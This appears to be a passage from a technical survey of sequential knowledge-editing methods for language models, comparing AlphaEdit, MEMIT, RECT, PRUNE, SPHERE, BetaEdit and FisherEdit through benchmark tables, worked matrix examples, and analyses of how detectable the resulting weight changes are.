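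Yang and colleagues found further support for this in a control experiment for FisherEdit, which replaces the projector with a penalty on changes to important weights. The control gave every weight the same importance, which leaves AlphaEdit's objective without the projector P. After 1,000 sequential CounterFact edits, this version scored 99.90 on efficacy, 91.02 on generalization and 72.22 on specificity. AlphaEdit scored 99.79, 90.15 and 73.25, so the projector added at most about one point of specificity.

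Lowering the threshold makes P remove more directions. Yang and colleagues found that this improved specificity but greatly reduced efficacy and generalization. They conclude that the removed directions contain information the edit needs, as well as knowledge to protect. AlphaEdit therefore still has the trade-off between new and old facts that it was meant to remove, now controlled by the threshold and the ridge weight.

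Fang and colleagues, by contrast, report that adding their projection code to MEMIT and to two editors that modify the update in other ways, RECT and PRUNE, improved editing performance by an average of 28 percent and general abilities by 43 percent. The test by Yang and colleagues isolates the projector more directly because it changes nothing else, but it covers only one model, and they use the result to argue for their own editor. The Qwen3 results in *Moir* also show that the projector can matter, because replacing the keys behind C would otherwise have no effect. *Moir* chose the best threshold for each model, so its projectors may have removed more directions than the default threshold would.

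### The original test

Fang and colleagues wrote 2,000 facts into each of three models, in 20 successive batches of 100. They edited layers 4 to 8 in Llama-3-8B, 3 to 8 in GPT-J and 13 to 17 in GPT-2 XL. On CounterFact, the scores were:

| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none | 7.85 | 10.58 | 89.48 |
| | MEMIT | 65.65 | 64.65 | 51.56 |
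| | AlphaEdit | 98.90 | 94.22 | 67.88 |
| GPT-J | none | 16.22 | 18.56 | 83.11 |
| | MEMIT | 98.55 | 95.50 | 63.64 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.75 | 96.38 | 75.48 |
| GPT-2 XL | none | 22.23 | 24.34 | 78.53 |
| | MEMIT | 94.70 | 85.82 | 60.50 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.50 | 93.95 | 66.39 |

AlphaEdit scored higher than MEMIT on all three measures in every model, but its lead varied widely. On efficacy, it was 33 points ahead on Llama-3-8B but only about one point ahead on GPT-J. Its specificity was well below that of the unedited models, by 22 points on Llama-3-8B, 12 on GPT-2 XL and 8 on GPT-J. Specificity measures whether facts about neighbouring subjects are preserved, as they should be, so the null space evidently didn't cover many of them.

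AlphaEdit preserved general abilities better than the other editors did. Llama-3-8B kept its original scores on six language tasks, including sentiment classification and a broad knowledge test called MMLU, after 3,000 AlphaEdit edits. With the other editors, its scores were falling rapidly towards zero by 2,000 edits.

AlphaEdit's large advantage over MEMIT on Llama-3-8B comes from writing the facts in sequence. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,000 CounterFact facts into the instruction-tuned version of that model in a single batch. The advantage disappeared, with an efficacy of 95.6 for AlphaEdit and 97.4 for MEMIT.

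In sequential editing, the term that protects earlier edits makes a large difference, and other editors can use it too. Liu, Liu and Li wrote facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time, with and without such a term. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, efficacy was 95.6 percent with the term and zero without it. They then included the term in both MEMIT and AlphaEdit and continued to 5,000 edits, and neither editor was better on every model. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT still had an efficacy of 87.1 percent, while AlphaEdit had fallen to zero. On GPT-J, MEMIT had 74.5 percent and AlphaEdit 95.9 percent. These scores use a stricter test than usual for CounterFact, in which the new answer must be the model's top prediction.

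### Repeating the test with newer models and more edits

Suresh and Hariharan repeated the original experiment in 2026 with the published code and reproduced its main scores. Their efficacy, generalization and specificity scores were within about one point of the originals on CounterFact and about two points on zsRE. On Llama-3-8B, for example, efficacy was 99.25 and specificity was 68.96.

They also tried five models that Fang and colleagues hadn't used. AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, where efficacy reached 99.80 and specificity fell only from 84.0 to 80.0. It also worked on two small Llama-3.2 models, although specificity fell by more than 20 points on both. It failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, where efficacy was only 48.9 and 45.3.

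Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the designs of these two models are responsible. Phi-3 combines matrices that Llama models keep separate, which may lead the code to compute keys in the wrong place. Gemma-2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the hidden state, so a change to W doesn't change the hidden state by the intended amount. Neither explanation is specific to the null space, and both problems would probably affect MEMIT, which the study didn't run on these models. The Phi-3 result may also reflect an error in the evaluation, because the unedited model gave "Paris" and "Berlin" nearly the same probability on a test prompt.

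The study then went beyond the 3,000 edits of the original paper. Efficacy on CounterFact changed as follows:

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

A model that ranked CounterFact's two answers at random would score about 50. After 5,000 edits, all four models scored close to that on efficacy, generalization and specificity, which suggests that they no longer distinguished between the answers.

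The recovery at 10,000 edits is hard to explain, particularly for GPT-J, since each run adds new edits to the same weights. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or a fault in the evaluation. Other evidence suggests an evaluation fault at 5,000 edits. In the same study, GPT-J's scores on general language tasks declined only gradually, with no collapse at 5,000 edits. Liu, Liu and Li also measured an efficacy of 95.9 for GPT-J after 5,000 edits, under a stricter test and with one fact per step.

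The failure on Llama-3-8B is better supported. Liu, Liu and Li found zero efficacy at 5,000 edits, and *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports that general abilities collapsed over 10,000 edits in batches of 100. Suresh and Hariharan saw the model's MMLU score fall from about 0.6 to near 0.1 over the same number of edits. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. The model also became worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous.

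Suresh and Hariharan suggest saturation of the null space as a possible cause: earlier edits use up the directions available for new ones. This is a conjecture, since they didn't measure how much of the null space the edits occupied. Counting dimensions makes it plausible for GPT-2 XL, whose keys have only 6,400 entries, but less so for Llama-3-8B. If Llama-3-8B's null space is as large as Yang and colleagues found, 5,000 edits can occupy at most 5,000 of the more than 14,200 available dimensions in each layer.

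BetaEdit offers evidence for a different cause. It puts the preservation term back into the objective and, every 1,000 edits, recomputes P so that the null space also excludes the keys of edited facts. This leaves fewer directions for new edits, which should make saturation worse. Yet on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CounterFact efficacy was 89.0 after 5,000 edits and 73.2 after 10,000, while AlphaEdit scored zero at both points. Removing either change brought efficacy at 5,000 edits back to zero. For this model, leakage and interference between edits therefore seem a better explanation than saturation.

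Suresh and Hariharan also found that the edited models generated incoherent text, and they couldn't reproduce the original scores for fluency or consistency. Fluency, which measures how little the text repeats itself, was 8 to 15 percent lower than reported. Consistency, which measures the text's similarity to a Wikipedia text about the new answer, was lower by a factor of three to ten.

The published code for generating text was part of the cause, because it handles prompts of different lengths incorrectly. With this code, the unedited Llama-3-8B scored 568.7 for fluency and the edited version scored 569.5, so editing didn't cause the low scores there. Replacing the code with a standard function brought the unedited model's consistency closer to the published value. But the edited models still wrote incoherent text, and Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the code or AlphaEdit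 itself caused the remaining problem. Fang and colleagues show fluent examples from their own runs. After an edit that moved the Indian region of Lower Assam to Romania, GPT-2 XL wrote ordinary sentences about travelling there, although it also named Bari as Romania's capital.

### What specificity scores reveal about preservation

Liu, Xu and colleagues question whether the usual specificity scores can show that an editor preserves knowledge. These scores compare the edited model's answers with a dataset's reference answers rather than with the model's answers before the edit. On 2,000 of zsRE's unrelated questions, they found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers before editing matched the reference only about 33 percent of the time, so the model had no correct knowledge to preserve on the rest.

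The scoring method hides this because it shows the model the reference answer one token at a time and counts how many tokens the model predicts correctly. A model that has just seen "Massachusetts" may predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. The model still predicted 37.6 percent of the tokens correctly on questions it got wrong, compared with 40.6 percent on questions it got right. CounterFact tests only whether the true answer is still more probable than the new one, so it can miss large changes in the model's other predictions.

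Liu, Xu and colleagues therefore compared each edited model with its unedited version using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. They also counted how often the most probable next token stayed the same. To test these measures, they wrote 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct with MEMIT and varied λ, the weight on old knowledge, from 150 to 1,500,000. The usual specificity score stayed between 87.1 and 89.7, while the KL divergence fell from 0.552 to 0.015 and the share of unchanged top predictions rose from 74.1 to 95.4 percent.

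The usual score is sometimes more sensitive than this. It rose by 14 points when Yoon and colleagues increased λ on Llama-3-8B, and it fell by 22 points in AlphaEdit's original test on the same model. It can detect severe damage, but a high score doesn't show that a model's behaviour is unchanged.

The choice of measure affects how AlphaEdit compares with MEMIT. Liu, Xu and colleagues wrote 2,000 facts with each editor in a single batch:

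| Dataset | Editor | Usual specificity | KL divergence | Top prediction unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | MEMIT | 87.7 | 0.43 | 76.8 |
| | AlphaEdit | 87.2 | 0.63 | 71.2 |
| zsRE | MEMIT | 43.3 | 0.59 | 46.0 |
| | AlphaEdit | 45.3 | 0.92 | 32.6 |

On CounterFact, the usual score is almost the same for both editors, but both direct comparisons show that AlphaEdit changed the model more. On zsRE, AlphaEdit has the better usual score, which is also higher than the unedited model's 38.6, although two thirds of the top predictions on unrelated questions had changed. The direct measures cover only the first token after each question, not a whole answer. Still, their results match what the formulas suggest for this model, since MEMIT uses all of C to determine where to write, whereas AlphaEdit with a projector close to the identity uses very little of it.

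## Trimming or reshaping the update: RECT, PRUNE and later regularizers

AlphaEdit restricts an update before solving for it. RECT and PRUNE change the update matrix after an editor such as ROME or MEMIT has computed it, so they work with almost any editor. More recent methods revise AlphaEdit's projection or replace it with another penalty.

### RECT keeps the largest relative changes

In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested four editors on eight general tasks, including summarization, reasoning and question answering. Scores tended to fall as edits accumulated. They blame excessive changes to the weights, which fit the model too closely to the edited facts. Their remedy, RECT (RElative Change in weighT), compares every entry of ΔW with the original weight in the same position:

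```
δᵢⱼ = |ΔWᵢⱼ / Wᵢⱼ|

new ΔWᵢⱼ = ΔWᵢⱼ   if δᵢⱼ is among the largest k percent
           0       otherwise
```

RECT's published rule removes the entries of an update that are smallest relative to the weights they modify. It can therefore remove a large change to a large weight and keep a smaller change to a small weight. Liu, Liu and Li instead describe RECT as removing the entries of smallest magnitude.

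We can see this by applying RECT to the ROME update from the first toy case, with invented original weights and k = 50:

```
W =  0.5   3   1     ΔW =  0.75   1.5   0     after RECT =  0.75   1.5   0
     4     2   1           1      2     0                   0      2     0
```

RECT removes the entry 1 because it changes its weight by only 25 percent, and keeps the entry 0.75, which changes its weight by 150 percent. The Frobenius norm falls from 2.80 to 2.61, but the rank rises from one to two, with singular values of 2.54 and 0.59. The row space grows from the line through (1, 2, 0) to the plane spanned by the first two input directions. The edit is also weaker, changing the output for k = (2, 1, 0) by (3, 2) instead of (3, 4).

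The rise in rank is typical. Every entry of a single ROME update has the form aᵢbⱼ, and RECT multiplies it by a 1 or a 0 from a mask M. The result equals diag(a)·M·diag(b), so if a and b have no zero entries, it has the same rank as M. The mask depends on the individual entries of W, which follow no simple pattern, so M probably has full rank. One edited fact in GPT-2 XL would then produce a weight difference of rank 1,600, though this is deduced from the rule rather than measured.

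One component would probably still dominate. If an editor kept a random 40 percent of the entries, and the entries of a and of b were all of similar size, then in a matrix with GPT-2 XL's dimensions the largest singular value would be about 40 percent of the original and roughly twenty times the next. RECT's selection isn't random, but the estimate shows that an edit can remain detectable even when the update has full rank.

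Zeroing entries also takes an update out of AlphaEdit's null space. Suppose that ordinary keys all point along (1, 1), so that an update in the null space must send this key to zero:

```
before:  2  −2     sends (1, 1) to (0, 0)
         1  −1

after:   2   0     sends (1, 1) to (2, 0)
         1  −1
```

The protection depended on the two entries in the upper row cancelling each other, and RECT removed one of them. After RECT, the identity ΔW = ΔW·P therefore holds only in special cases, such as when the null space is aligned with the coordinate axes.

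After a single edit, each entry in RECT's update is either exactly zero or changes its weight by more than some cut-off percentage. Rounding leaves a fainter version of this pattern in any editor's update. For example, bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, loses any change smaller than about 0.2 percent of a weight. RECT's cut-off can be much higher. Gu and colleagues measured relative changes over 100 single ROME edits of GPT-2 XL and found that, on average, a fifth of the entries changed by more than 7.7 percent. At k = 20, RECT would keep only that fifth, so its cut-off would be 7.7 percent.

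The combined change becomes less sparse as edits accumulate, because each update keeps different entries. If each edit kept 40 percent of entries, chosen independently, five edits would change 92 percent of the matrix. Real edits probably overlap more than this, since RECT favours positions where W is small.

In the original experiments, RECT with k = 40 kept over 94 percent of the editing performance of ROME and MEMIT and improved specificity. Keeping only 20 percent of the entries could weaken the edits, and keeping a random 40 percent worked less well than RECT's selection. General abilities improved as RECT removed more entries, so part of the benefit may come simply from the smaller change. Sentiment analysis scores remained a problem, and Gu and colleagues left larger numbers of edits to later work. Liu, Liu and Li found that, across 2,000 edits of Llama-3-8B, RECT somewhat slowed the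 growth of the accumulated weight difference but notably reduced editing performance.

### PRUNE compresses the largest singular values

Where RECT changes entries, PRUNE (Perturbation Restraint on Upper bouNd for Editing) changes singular values. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*. PRUNE adds up all the updates in a sequence, splits the sum into its rank-one components, and compares each singular value s with m, the largest singular value of the original W:

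```
F(s) = log_α(s) − log_α(m) + m    if s > m
F(s) = s                          if s ≤ m
```

PRUNE then rebuilds the update with the new singular values and the old singular vectors. The constant α controls the compression, and the experiments set it to 1.2, 1.5 and e, the base of natural logarithms.

For example, take m = 4, α = e and an accumulated update with singular values 10 and 1. The larger value becomes ln(10/4) + 4 = 4.92, and the smaller one doesn't change:

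```
before:  6    0.8   0        after:  2.95    0.8   0
         8   −0.6   0                3.93   −0.6   0
```

The norm falls from 10.05 to 5.02. The output change for the key (1, 0, 0) shrinks by half, while the change for (0, 1, 0) stays the same. PRUNE leaves the rank, row space and column space unchanged because F never turns a nonzero singular value into zero. An AlphaEdit update would therefore still satisfy ΔW = ΔW·P after PRUNE. Someone who has the original W and knows α can reverse the compression, since F assigns a different output to every input.

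The formula unintentionally enlarges some singular values when m is smaller than 1/ln α, which is about 5.5 for α = 1.2, because F then rises faster than s just above m. With m = 4 and α = 1.2, PRUNE enlarges every value between 4 and about 7.3, so 5 becomes 5.22. It compresses only values above that range, so 10 becomes 9.03. Ma and colleagues also tried a linear function that halves the excess over m. This function always compresses values above m, but it preserved abilities less well than the logarithm after many edits.

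### The condition-number argument

PRUNE's justification rests on the condition number of the edited matrix, κ = σ_max/σ_min, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. Ma and colleagues consider an old pair with Wk = v and ask how far the key would have to move for the edited matrix to return the same v. Their upper bound on the relative change in the key, ‖Δk‖/‖k‖, rises with κ, so a higher condition number allows the next edit to disturb old pairs more.

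They then measured κ while editing Llama-2-7B on CounterFact with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, an editor that trains a second network to turn gradients into weight updates. It rose quickly with all three. The smallest singular value of the edited matrix hardly changed, so the rise came from the largest one. The accumulated update had these largest singular values:

| Editor | After 10 edits | After 50 edits | After 100 edits | After 200 edits |
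|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 7.25 | 11.38 | 15.62 | 57.61 |
| MEMIT | 7.46 | 15.63 | 23.39 | 935 |
| MEND | 14.08 | 75.53 | 127.89 | 191.04 |

If m were 4, PRUNE with α = e would reduce MEMIT's 935 to about 9.5.

The measurements can't separate the effect of the condition number from that of the update's size. Since σ_min stayed almost constant, κ rose in proportion to σ_max, and any measure of a growing update would have followed the same curve. The model also never inverts W, and an edit changes the output for an unrelated key k by ΔW·k, which doesn't involve σ_min.

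The bound also has a demanding condition: the part of the update that lies in W's row space must be smaller than W's smallest singular value. Ma and colleagues checked some single updates and found them small compared with the norm of W, which is a much weaker condition. PRUNE acts only when the accumulated update exceeds W's largest singular value, and an update of that size probably violates the bound's condition.

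They also suggest that large singular values contain redundant information. If an editor wrote the same fact N times and each edit added the same matrix, the largest singular value would be N times too big. But ROME would add almost nothing after the first edit, because the residual would already be close to zero. The argument applies better to different facts whose keys and residuals overlap.

PRUNE preserves general abilities over moderate numbers of edits. After 100 zsRE edits, Llama-2-7B scored near zero on general tasks with plain MEMIT but stayed close to the unedited model with MEMIT and PRUNE. However, PRUNE extended MEND's useful range only from about 10 edits to 20.

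Most of these experiments applied PRUNE once, after the last edit. Applying it several times during the sequence worked better, raising efficacy after 500 ROME edits on GPT-2 XL from 56.8 to 84.6. Repeated use changes the later residuals, but the update's row space stays within the span of the same vectors C⁻¹kᵢ, because ROME edits only one layer and the keys entering that layer don't depend on its output matrix.

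PRUNE has no effect if no singular value exceeds m. This may explain why ROME and PRUNE have identical scores on Qwen2.5-7B in a comparison by Yang and colleagues (37.33 for efficacy, 40.92 for generalization and 65.52 for specificity).

### SPHERE weakens the update along W's main directions

Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, look at the angles between the rows of the edited matrix. They scale each row to length one, which places it on a sphere, and measure how tightly the rows cluster:

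```
energy = sum over all pairs i ≠ j of  1 / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ˢ,   with s > 0
```

A weight matrix has high energy when its rows point in similar directions. ROME's update can raise the energy because it adds some multiple of the same vector to each row. Liu, Gu and colleagues tracked the energy over 5,000 zsRE edits of Llama-3-8B with six editors, and found that editing scores collapsed when the energy changed sharply.

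Their theory explains less than this correlation suggests. They prove that a large change in energy implies a large change in outputs, but they assume orthonormal inputs, which makes the output change equal to ‖ΔW‖². The theorem therefore shows that a large change in energy requires a large update, not that keeping the energy stable protects knowledge. They also don't account for which input directions ordinary text uses.

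SPHERE (Sparse Projection for Hyperspherical Energy-Regularized Editing) begins with the eigenvectors of WᵀW that have the largest eigenvalues. It takes enough of them to account for half of the total eigenvalue sum and stacks them in a matrix U. After an editor has computed its update, SPHERE multiplies it on the right:

ΔW_new = ΔW(I − αUUᵀ)

Setting α = 1 would remove the components along U completely. The experiments used α = 0.5 with AlphaEdit and 0.8 with other editors, so the components keep 50 percent of their strength with AlphaEdit and 20 percent with the others. U is computed from the weights alone, whereas AlphaEdit's P is computed from the keys of ordinary text.

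We can return to ROME's toy update and suppose that W's main direction is (1, 0, 0). With α = 0.5, SPHERE halves the first column:

```
before:  0.75   1.5   0      after:  0.375   1.5   0
         1      2     0              0.5     2     0
```

The rank stays at one and the norm falls from 2.80 to 2.58. The row space changes from the line through (1, 2, 0) to the line through (1, 4, 0). The edit produces three quarters of the intended change for k.

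The published proof that SPHERE can't enlarge an update assumes α = 1, but the result holds for smaller values too. The matrix I − αUUᵀ has eigenvalues 1 and 1 − α, so it can't lengthen any row or raise any singular value. For α below 1 it also has an inverse, I + α/(1 − α)·UUᵀ, so the update keeps its rank and column space. An examiner who has the original W can compute U, undo the multiplication and recover the row space the update had before SPHERE. This also works for a whole sequence of edits if U stays fixed.

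On top of AlphaEdit, SPHERE generally takes the update out of the null space. Suppose that ordinary keys point along (1, 1) and that W's main direction is (1, 0). An update with the row (1, −1) sends (1, 1) to zero, but SPHERE with α = 0.5 turns the row into (0.5, −1), which sends it to −0.5. SPHERE thus gives up some of the protection that justifies AlphaEdit's projection, yet it performed better. Liu, Gu and colleagues edited in batches of 100 and scored CounterFact by whether the answer was the top prediction:

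| Model and number of edits | Measure | Unedited | MEMIT | RECT | PRUNE | AlphaEdit | AlphaEdit + SPHERE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 15,000 | Efficacy | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 1.19 | 4.37 | 52.89 |
| | Specificity | 18.09 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 5.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 5,000 | Efficacy | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 14.30 | 43.92 | 60.76 |
| | Specificity | 15.06 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 6.75 | 2.32 | 3.83 |

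SPHERE wrote far more facts than the other methods but lost most of the specificity on both models. PRUNE preserved specificity best on Qwen2.5-7B, where it also had higher efficacy on zsRE than plain AlphaEdit (47.9 against 42.0).

Liu, Gu and colleagues also compared the rows of the edited matrices. After 15,000 edits of Llama-3-8B, the cosine similarities between rows stayed close to the original pattern with SPHERE, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit left the rows clustered in a few directions. This difference is relevant to detection because row similarity might reveal an edit to somebody without the original model.

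### Successors that change AlphaEdit's projection

BetaEdit keeps a null-space projection but puts back the preservation term that AlphaEdit had dropped. For one batch, Liu, Liu and Li give the update as

ΔW = R KᵀP(λ₂I + (KKᵀ + λ₁C)P)⁻¹

where λ₂ is the ridge weight and λ₁ is the weight on preserved keys. Working in the eigenvectors of C shows what the extra term does. BetaEdit weights a retained direction with eigenvalue σ by 1/(λ₂ + λ₁σ) and excludes the others. It therefore combines AlphaEdit's cut-off with MEMIT's preference for directions that ordinary text hardly uses.

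With λ₂ = 10, the paper's value, and λ₁ = 15,000, its usual setting for MEMIT, a direction with eigenvalue 0.0001 gets 14 times the weight of one with eigenvalue 0.01. This assumes that the cut-off applies to C itself, but the paper defines it on a matrix that already includes the factor λ₁. Taken literally, that definition would limit the preservation penalty to at most 0.02 in every retained direction. This is negligible beside λ₂, so the extra term would hardly change the update.

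For a single batch, the update's rank is still at most the number of facts, and its row space still lies inside the null space. In a sequence, recomputing P each time makes the rows of later updates nearly orthogonal to the keys of earlier edits.

*EvoEdit* extends this idea by updating the projection as edits accumulate. It stores the protected directions as the columns of a matrix Q and uses P = I − QQᵀ, which avoids a compute-heavy decomposition of the full matrix. If P excludes every earlier key exactly, the term for earlier edits in AlphaEdit's objective becomes zero, and EvoEdit omits it. With one fact edited at a time, each update would then have the row P·k, the part of the new key at right angles to everything protected so far. The rows of different edits would be mutually orthogonal, as in the Gram–Schmidt procedure. An examiner who recovered one of these rows would have only part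 of the subject's key, without any overlap with earlier subjects' keys.

*LOKI* (2026) replaces the projection with one that needs no sample of preserved keys. It also chooses which layers to edit for each fact. A long sequence of edits could therefore leave changes in many layers, with only some of the facts in each.

### FisherEdit gives every weight its own penalty

FisherEdit, by Yang and colleagues, drops the projection and penalizes changes to individual weights. It minimizes

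```
‖ΔW·K − R‖²  +  ‖ΔW·Kₚ‖²  +  λ · Σ Fᵢⱼ ΔWᵢⱼ²
 new facts      earlier edits     weighted size
```

Fᵢⱼ is the average squared gradient of the model's loss with respect to the weight Wᵢⱼ, computed once from 1,000 MMLU questions. A high value means the model's predictions are sensitive to this weight. For small weight changes, the penalty approximates the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions, up to a constant.

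Each row of ΔW has its own penalties, so each row has its own solution. For a single fact and no earlier edits, row i is

rᵢ kᵀDᵢ⁻¹ / (λ + kᵀDᵢ⁻¹k)

where Dᵢ is the diagonal matrix of the Fisher values in row i. With k = (2, 1, 0), r = (3, 4) and λ = 1, two rows with different Fisher values give

```
F =  4   1   1       ΔW =  0.50   1.00   0
     1   4   1             1.52   0.19   0
```

The two rows point in different directions, so one fact produces a matrix of rank two, with singular values of 1.70 and 0.84. If both rows had the values 4, 1 and 1, the update would be a scaled copy of ROME's rank-one matrix. In a real model, the update for a single fact has the same rank as the matrix with entries 1/Fᵢⱼ, which is generally full rank.

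How far ΔW departs from rank one depends on the Fisher values in F. The gradient for a weight is the product of an output-side factor and an entry of the key, summed over tokens. If these two factors varied independently, F and ΔW would both be close to rank one, and one singular value of ΔW could still dominate.

A penalty on separate weights also doesn't reflect whether changes cancel for ordinary keys. If F₁₁ and F₁₂ are equal, adding (1, 1) to the first row gets the same penalty as adding (1, −1), even when ordinary keys all lie along (1, 1) and the second change therefore leaves their outputs unchanged. C and P capture this difference because they describe whole input directions.

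After sequential CounterFact edits of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, FisherEdit scored 99.90 for efficacy, 90.92 for generalization and 75.68 for specificity. Its specificity was 2.4 points higher than AlphaEdit's on this model and less than one point higher on Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo-3-7B. Generalization improved more on those two models, by seven and four points. The differences in specificity are hard to interpret, because Liu, Xu and colleagues found that the usual score changes only slightly when protection is stronger.

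### Structural effects on the weight difference

The table describes ΔW in one edited layer. Its entries are deduced from the formulas, and "usually" marks effects that depend on the particular weights.

| Editor | Sparsity | Rank | Singular values | Row space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, MEMIT, EMMET | Dense | At most the number of facts | No explicit limit | Keys reweighted by C⁻¹ |
| AlphaEdit | Dense | At most the number of facts | No explicit limit | Keys projected by P |
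| RECT | Sparse after one edit, denser after many | Usually rises to full rank | For one fact, the largest falls and many small ones appear | Usually expands and leaves the null space |
| PRUNE | Dense | Unchanged | Compresses large values above W's largest, but can enlarge those just above it | Unchanged when applied once |
| SPHERE, α < 1 | Dense | Unchanged | None increases | Turns away from W's main directions |
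| BetaEdit | Dense | At most the number of facts | No explicit limit | Projected and reweighted keys, with P changing during a sequence |
| EvoEdit | Dense | At most the number of facts | No explicit limit | Parts of new keys at right angles to earlier ones |
| FisherEdit | Dense | Usually full, even for one fact | Depends on how far F is from rank one | Usually expands, since each row has its own direction |

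## Does protecting old knowledge make the weight difference smaller?

If an editor must store a new fact exactly, protecting old knowledge can't make the smallest possible update any smaller, because each added requirement can only rule out possible updates. This limit doesn't apply to MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which may store a fact only partly, so their updates can be small simply because they store less of the fact. The answer also depends on whether we measure one update or the sum of many, since small updates can add up to a large change in the weights.

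### Limits on an exact edit

Suppose an update sends the key k to the whole residual r. A matrix can't stretch a vector by more than its Frobenius norm, so ‖r‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖‖k‖, and therefore

‖ΔW‖ ≥ ‖r‖ / ‖k‖

The update r kᵀ/(kᵀk) reaches this minimum. If the update must also lie in the null space, then ΔW = ΔW·P, so ΔW sends Pk to r as well. The same argument gives

‖ΔW‖ ≥ ‖r‖ / ‖Pk‖

Projection never lengthens a vector, so the second minimum is at least as large as the first. The size of the increase depends on the key. If P removes half of the key's squared length, the second minimum is 1.41 times the first.

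By contrast, projecting a finished update ΔW to get ΔW·P never makes it larger, but may lose part of the fact. In the first toy case, ROME's update has a norm of 2.80. Removing the first input direction reduces the norm to 2.50 and halves the change in the output for k. Storing the whole fact without that direction requires a norm of 5.

AlphaEdit includes the projection when it solves for the update, and its ridge term then holds the size down. For one fact and a ridge weight of 1, the norm and the share of the residual it writes are

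```
norm   =  ‖r‖ ‖Pk‖ / (1 + ‖Pk‖²)
share  =  ‖Pk‖² / (1 + ‖Pk‖²)
```

A fair comparison of update sizes has to account for the share of the intended change that each update writes. For an edit restricted to the null space, dividing the norm by this share gives ‖r‖/‖Pk‖, the smallest norm an exact edit there can have. MEMIT's update is a scaled-down copy of ROME's and writes a correspondingly smaller share.

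### Three cases with different results

In these three cases, ‖r‖ = 1 and P keeps the directions in which C has an eigenvalue below 0.01:

| C (diagonal) | k | Smallest exact update | ROME | Exact, in null space | AlphaEdit | Share AlphaEdit writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 1, 0.005 | (3, 2, 1) | 0.27 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 100, 1, 0.005 | (3, 2, 0.1) | 0.28 | 3.30 | 10.0 | 0.099 | 1% |
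| 100, 0.005, 10⁻⁸ | (3, 1, 0.001) | 0.32 | about 333 | about 1.0 | 0.50 | 50% |

In the first case, ROME's update and the exact null-space update are almost the same size. AlphaEdit's update is half as large, but it writes half as much of the residual. In the second case, the key has only a small component in the null space, so the exact null-space update needs three times the norm of ROME's. AlphaEdit's update is tiny, but it leaves 99 percent of the residual unwritten.

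The third case reverses the order. ROME's update is 333 times as large as the null-space one, because ROME minimizes the disturbance to preserved keys without limiting the update's size. The key has a component of 0.001 in a direction that ordinary text almost never uses, and ROME makes a large change in that direction. For an exact edit, the total squared change in preserved outputs is 0.0033 with ROME, about a third less than the 0.0050 with the null-space update.

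AlphaEdit's update has a smaller norm than ROME's in all three cases, but that doesn't always hold either. Suppose C has eigenvalues of 0.011 and 0.009, one above the threshold and one below it, and k = (10, 1). ROME writes the whole fact with a norm of 0.10, mostly in the first direction. AlphaEdit can't use that direction, so it writes only half of the fact, with a norm of 0.50.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit may change the weights less than ROME does. Its projector P is close to the identity on this model, so an exact null-space edit would be near the smallest possible size unless the key lies mostly in the few directions that P removes. ROME's update would be larger to the extent that the remaining eigenvalues of C differ from one another. Checking this would require the values of ‖Pk‖ for edited subjects, which none of the norm studies below reports.

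### The ridge sets a ceiling

The ratio ‖Pk‖/(1 + ‖Pk‖²) is never above one half, so AlphaEdit's update for one fact can't exceed half the length of the residual, whatever the key. With a ridge weight of λ, the limit for a whole batch is

‖ΔW‖ ≤ ‖R‖ / (2√λ)

MEMIT has a similar limit, but it depends on the smallest eigenvalue of its weighted C instead of the ridge weight. If that eigenvalue is tiny, as in the third case, the limit is too high to have any effect.

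Published ridge weights go well above 1. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026), a study of recovering edits through prompts, uses 10, which lowers the ceiling to about 0.16‖R‖. In the first case above, AlphaEdit would then write only 9 percent of the residual. To write 90 percent, it would need a key with ‖Pk‖² = 90.

A weaker ridge penalty allows larger weight updates. When Yang and colleagues made AlphaEdit's penalty very weak, its editing scores collapsed even with the projector in place. They conclude that much of AlphaEdit's robustness comes from the ridge penalty limiting the size of updates, though they infer this from editing scores rather than from measured update norms.

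### Why the norm of W is a poor substitute for the norm of ΔW

Most published curves show the norm of the whole edited matrix, usually as a multiple of its original value. The norm of the update itself, ΔW, can be very different. If ΔW is a tenth as large as the original matrix W and at right angles to it (treating both matrices as long vectors), the edited matrix's norm is only 0.5 percent larger than W's. The curve would look flat, but an examiner who subtracts the original weights would easily find the update.

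An even larger change can fail to show up on such a curve. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) multiplies W by random orthogonal matrices, which rotate its columns without changing their lengths, and presents the stable norm as an advantage over adding an update. But in a high-dimensional space, a random rotation leaves almost every column nearly perpendicular to its original direction, so the norm of the weight difference is about 1.41 times that of W. The stable norm may help the model keep working, but someone with the original weights can still measure the full change.

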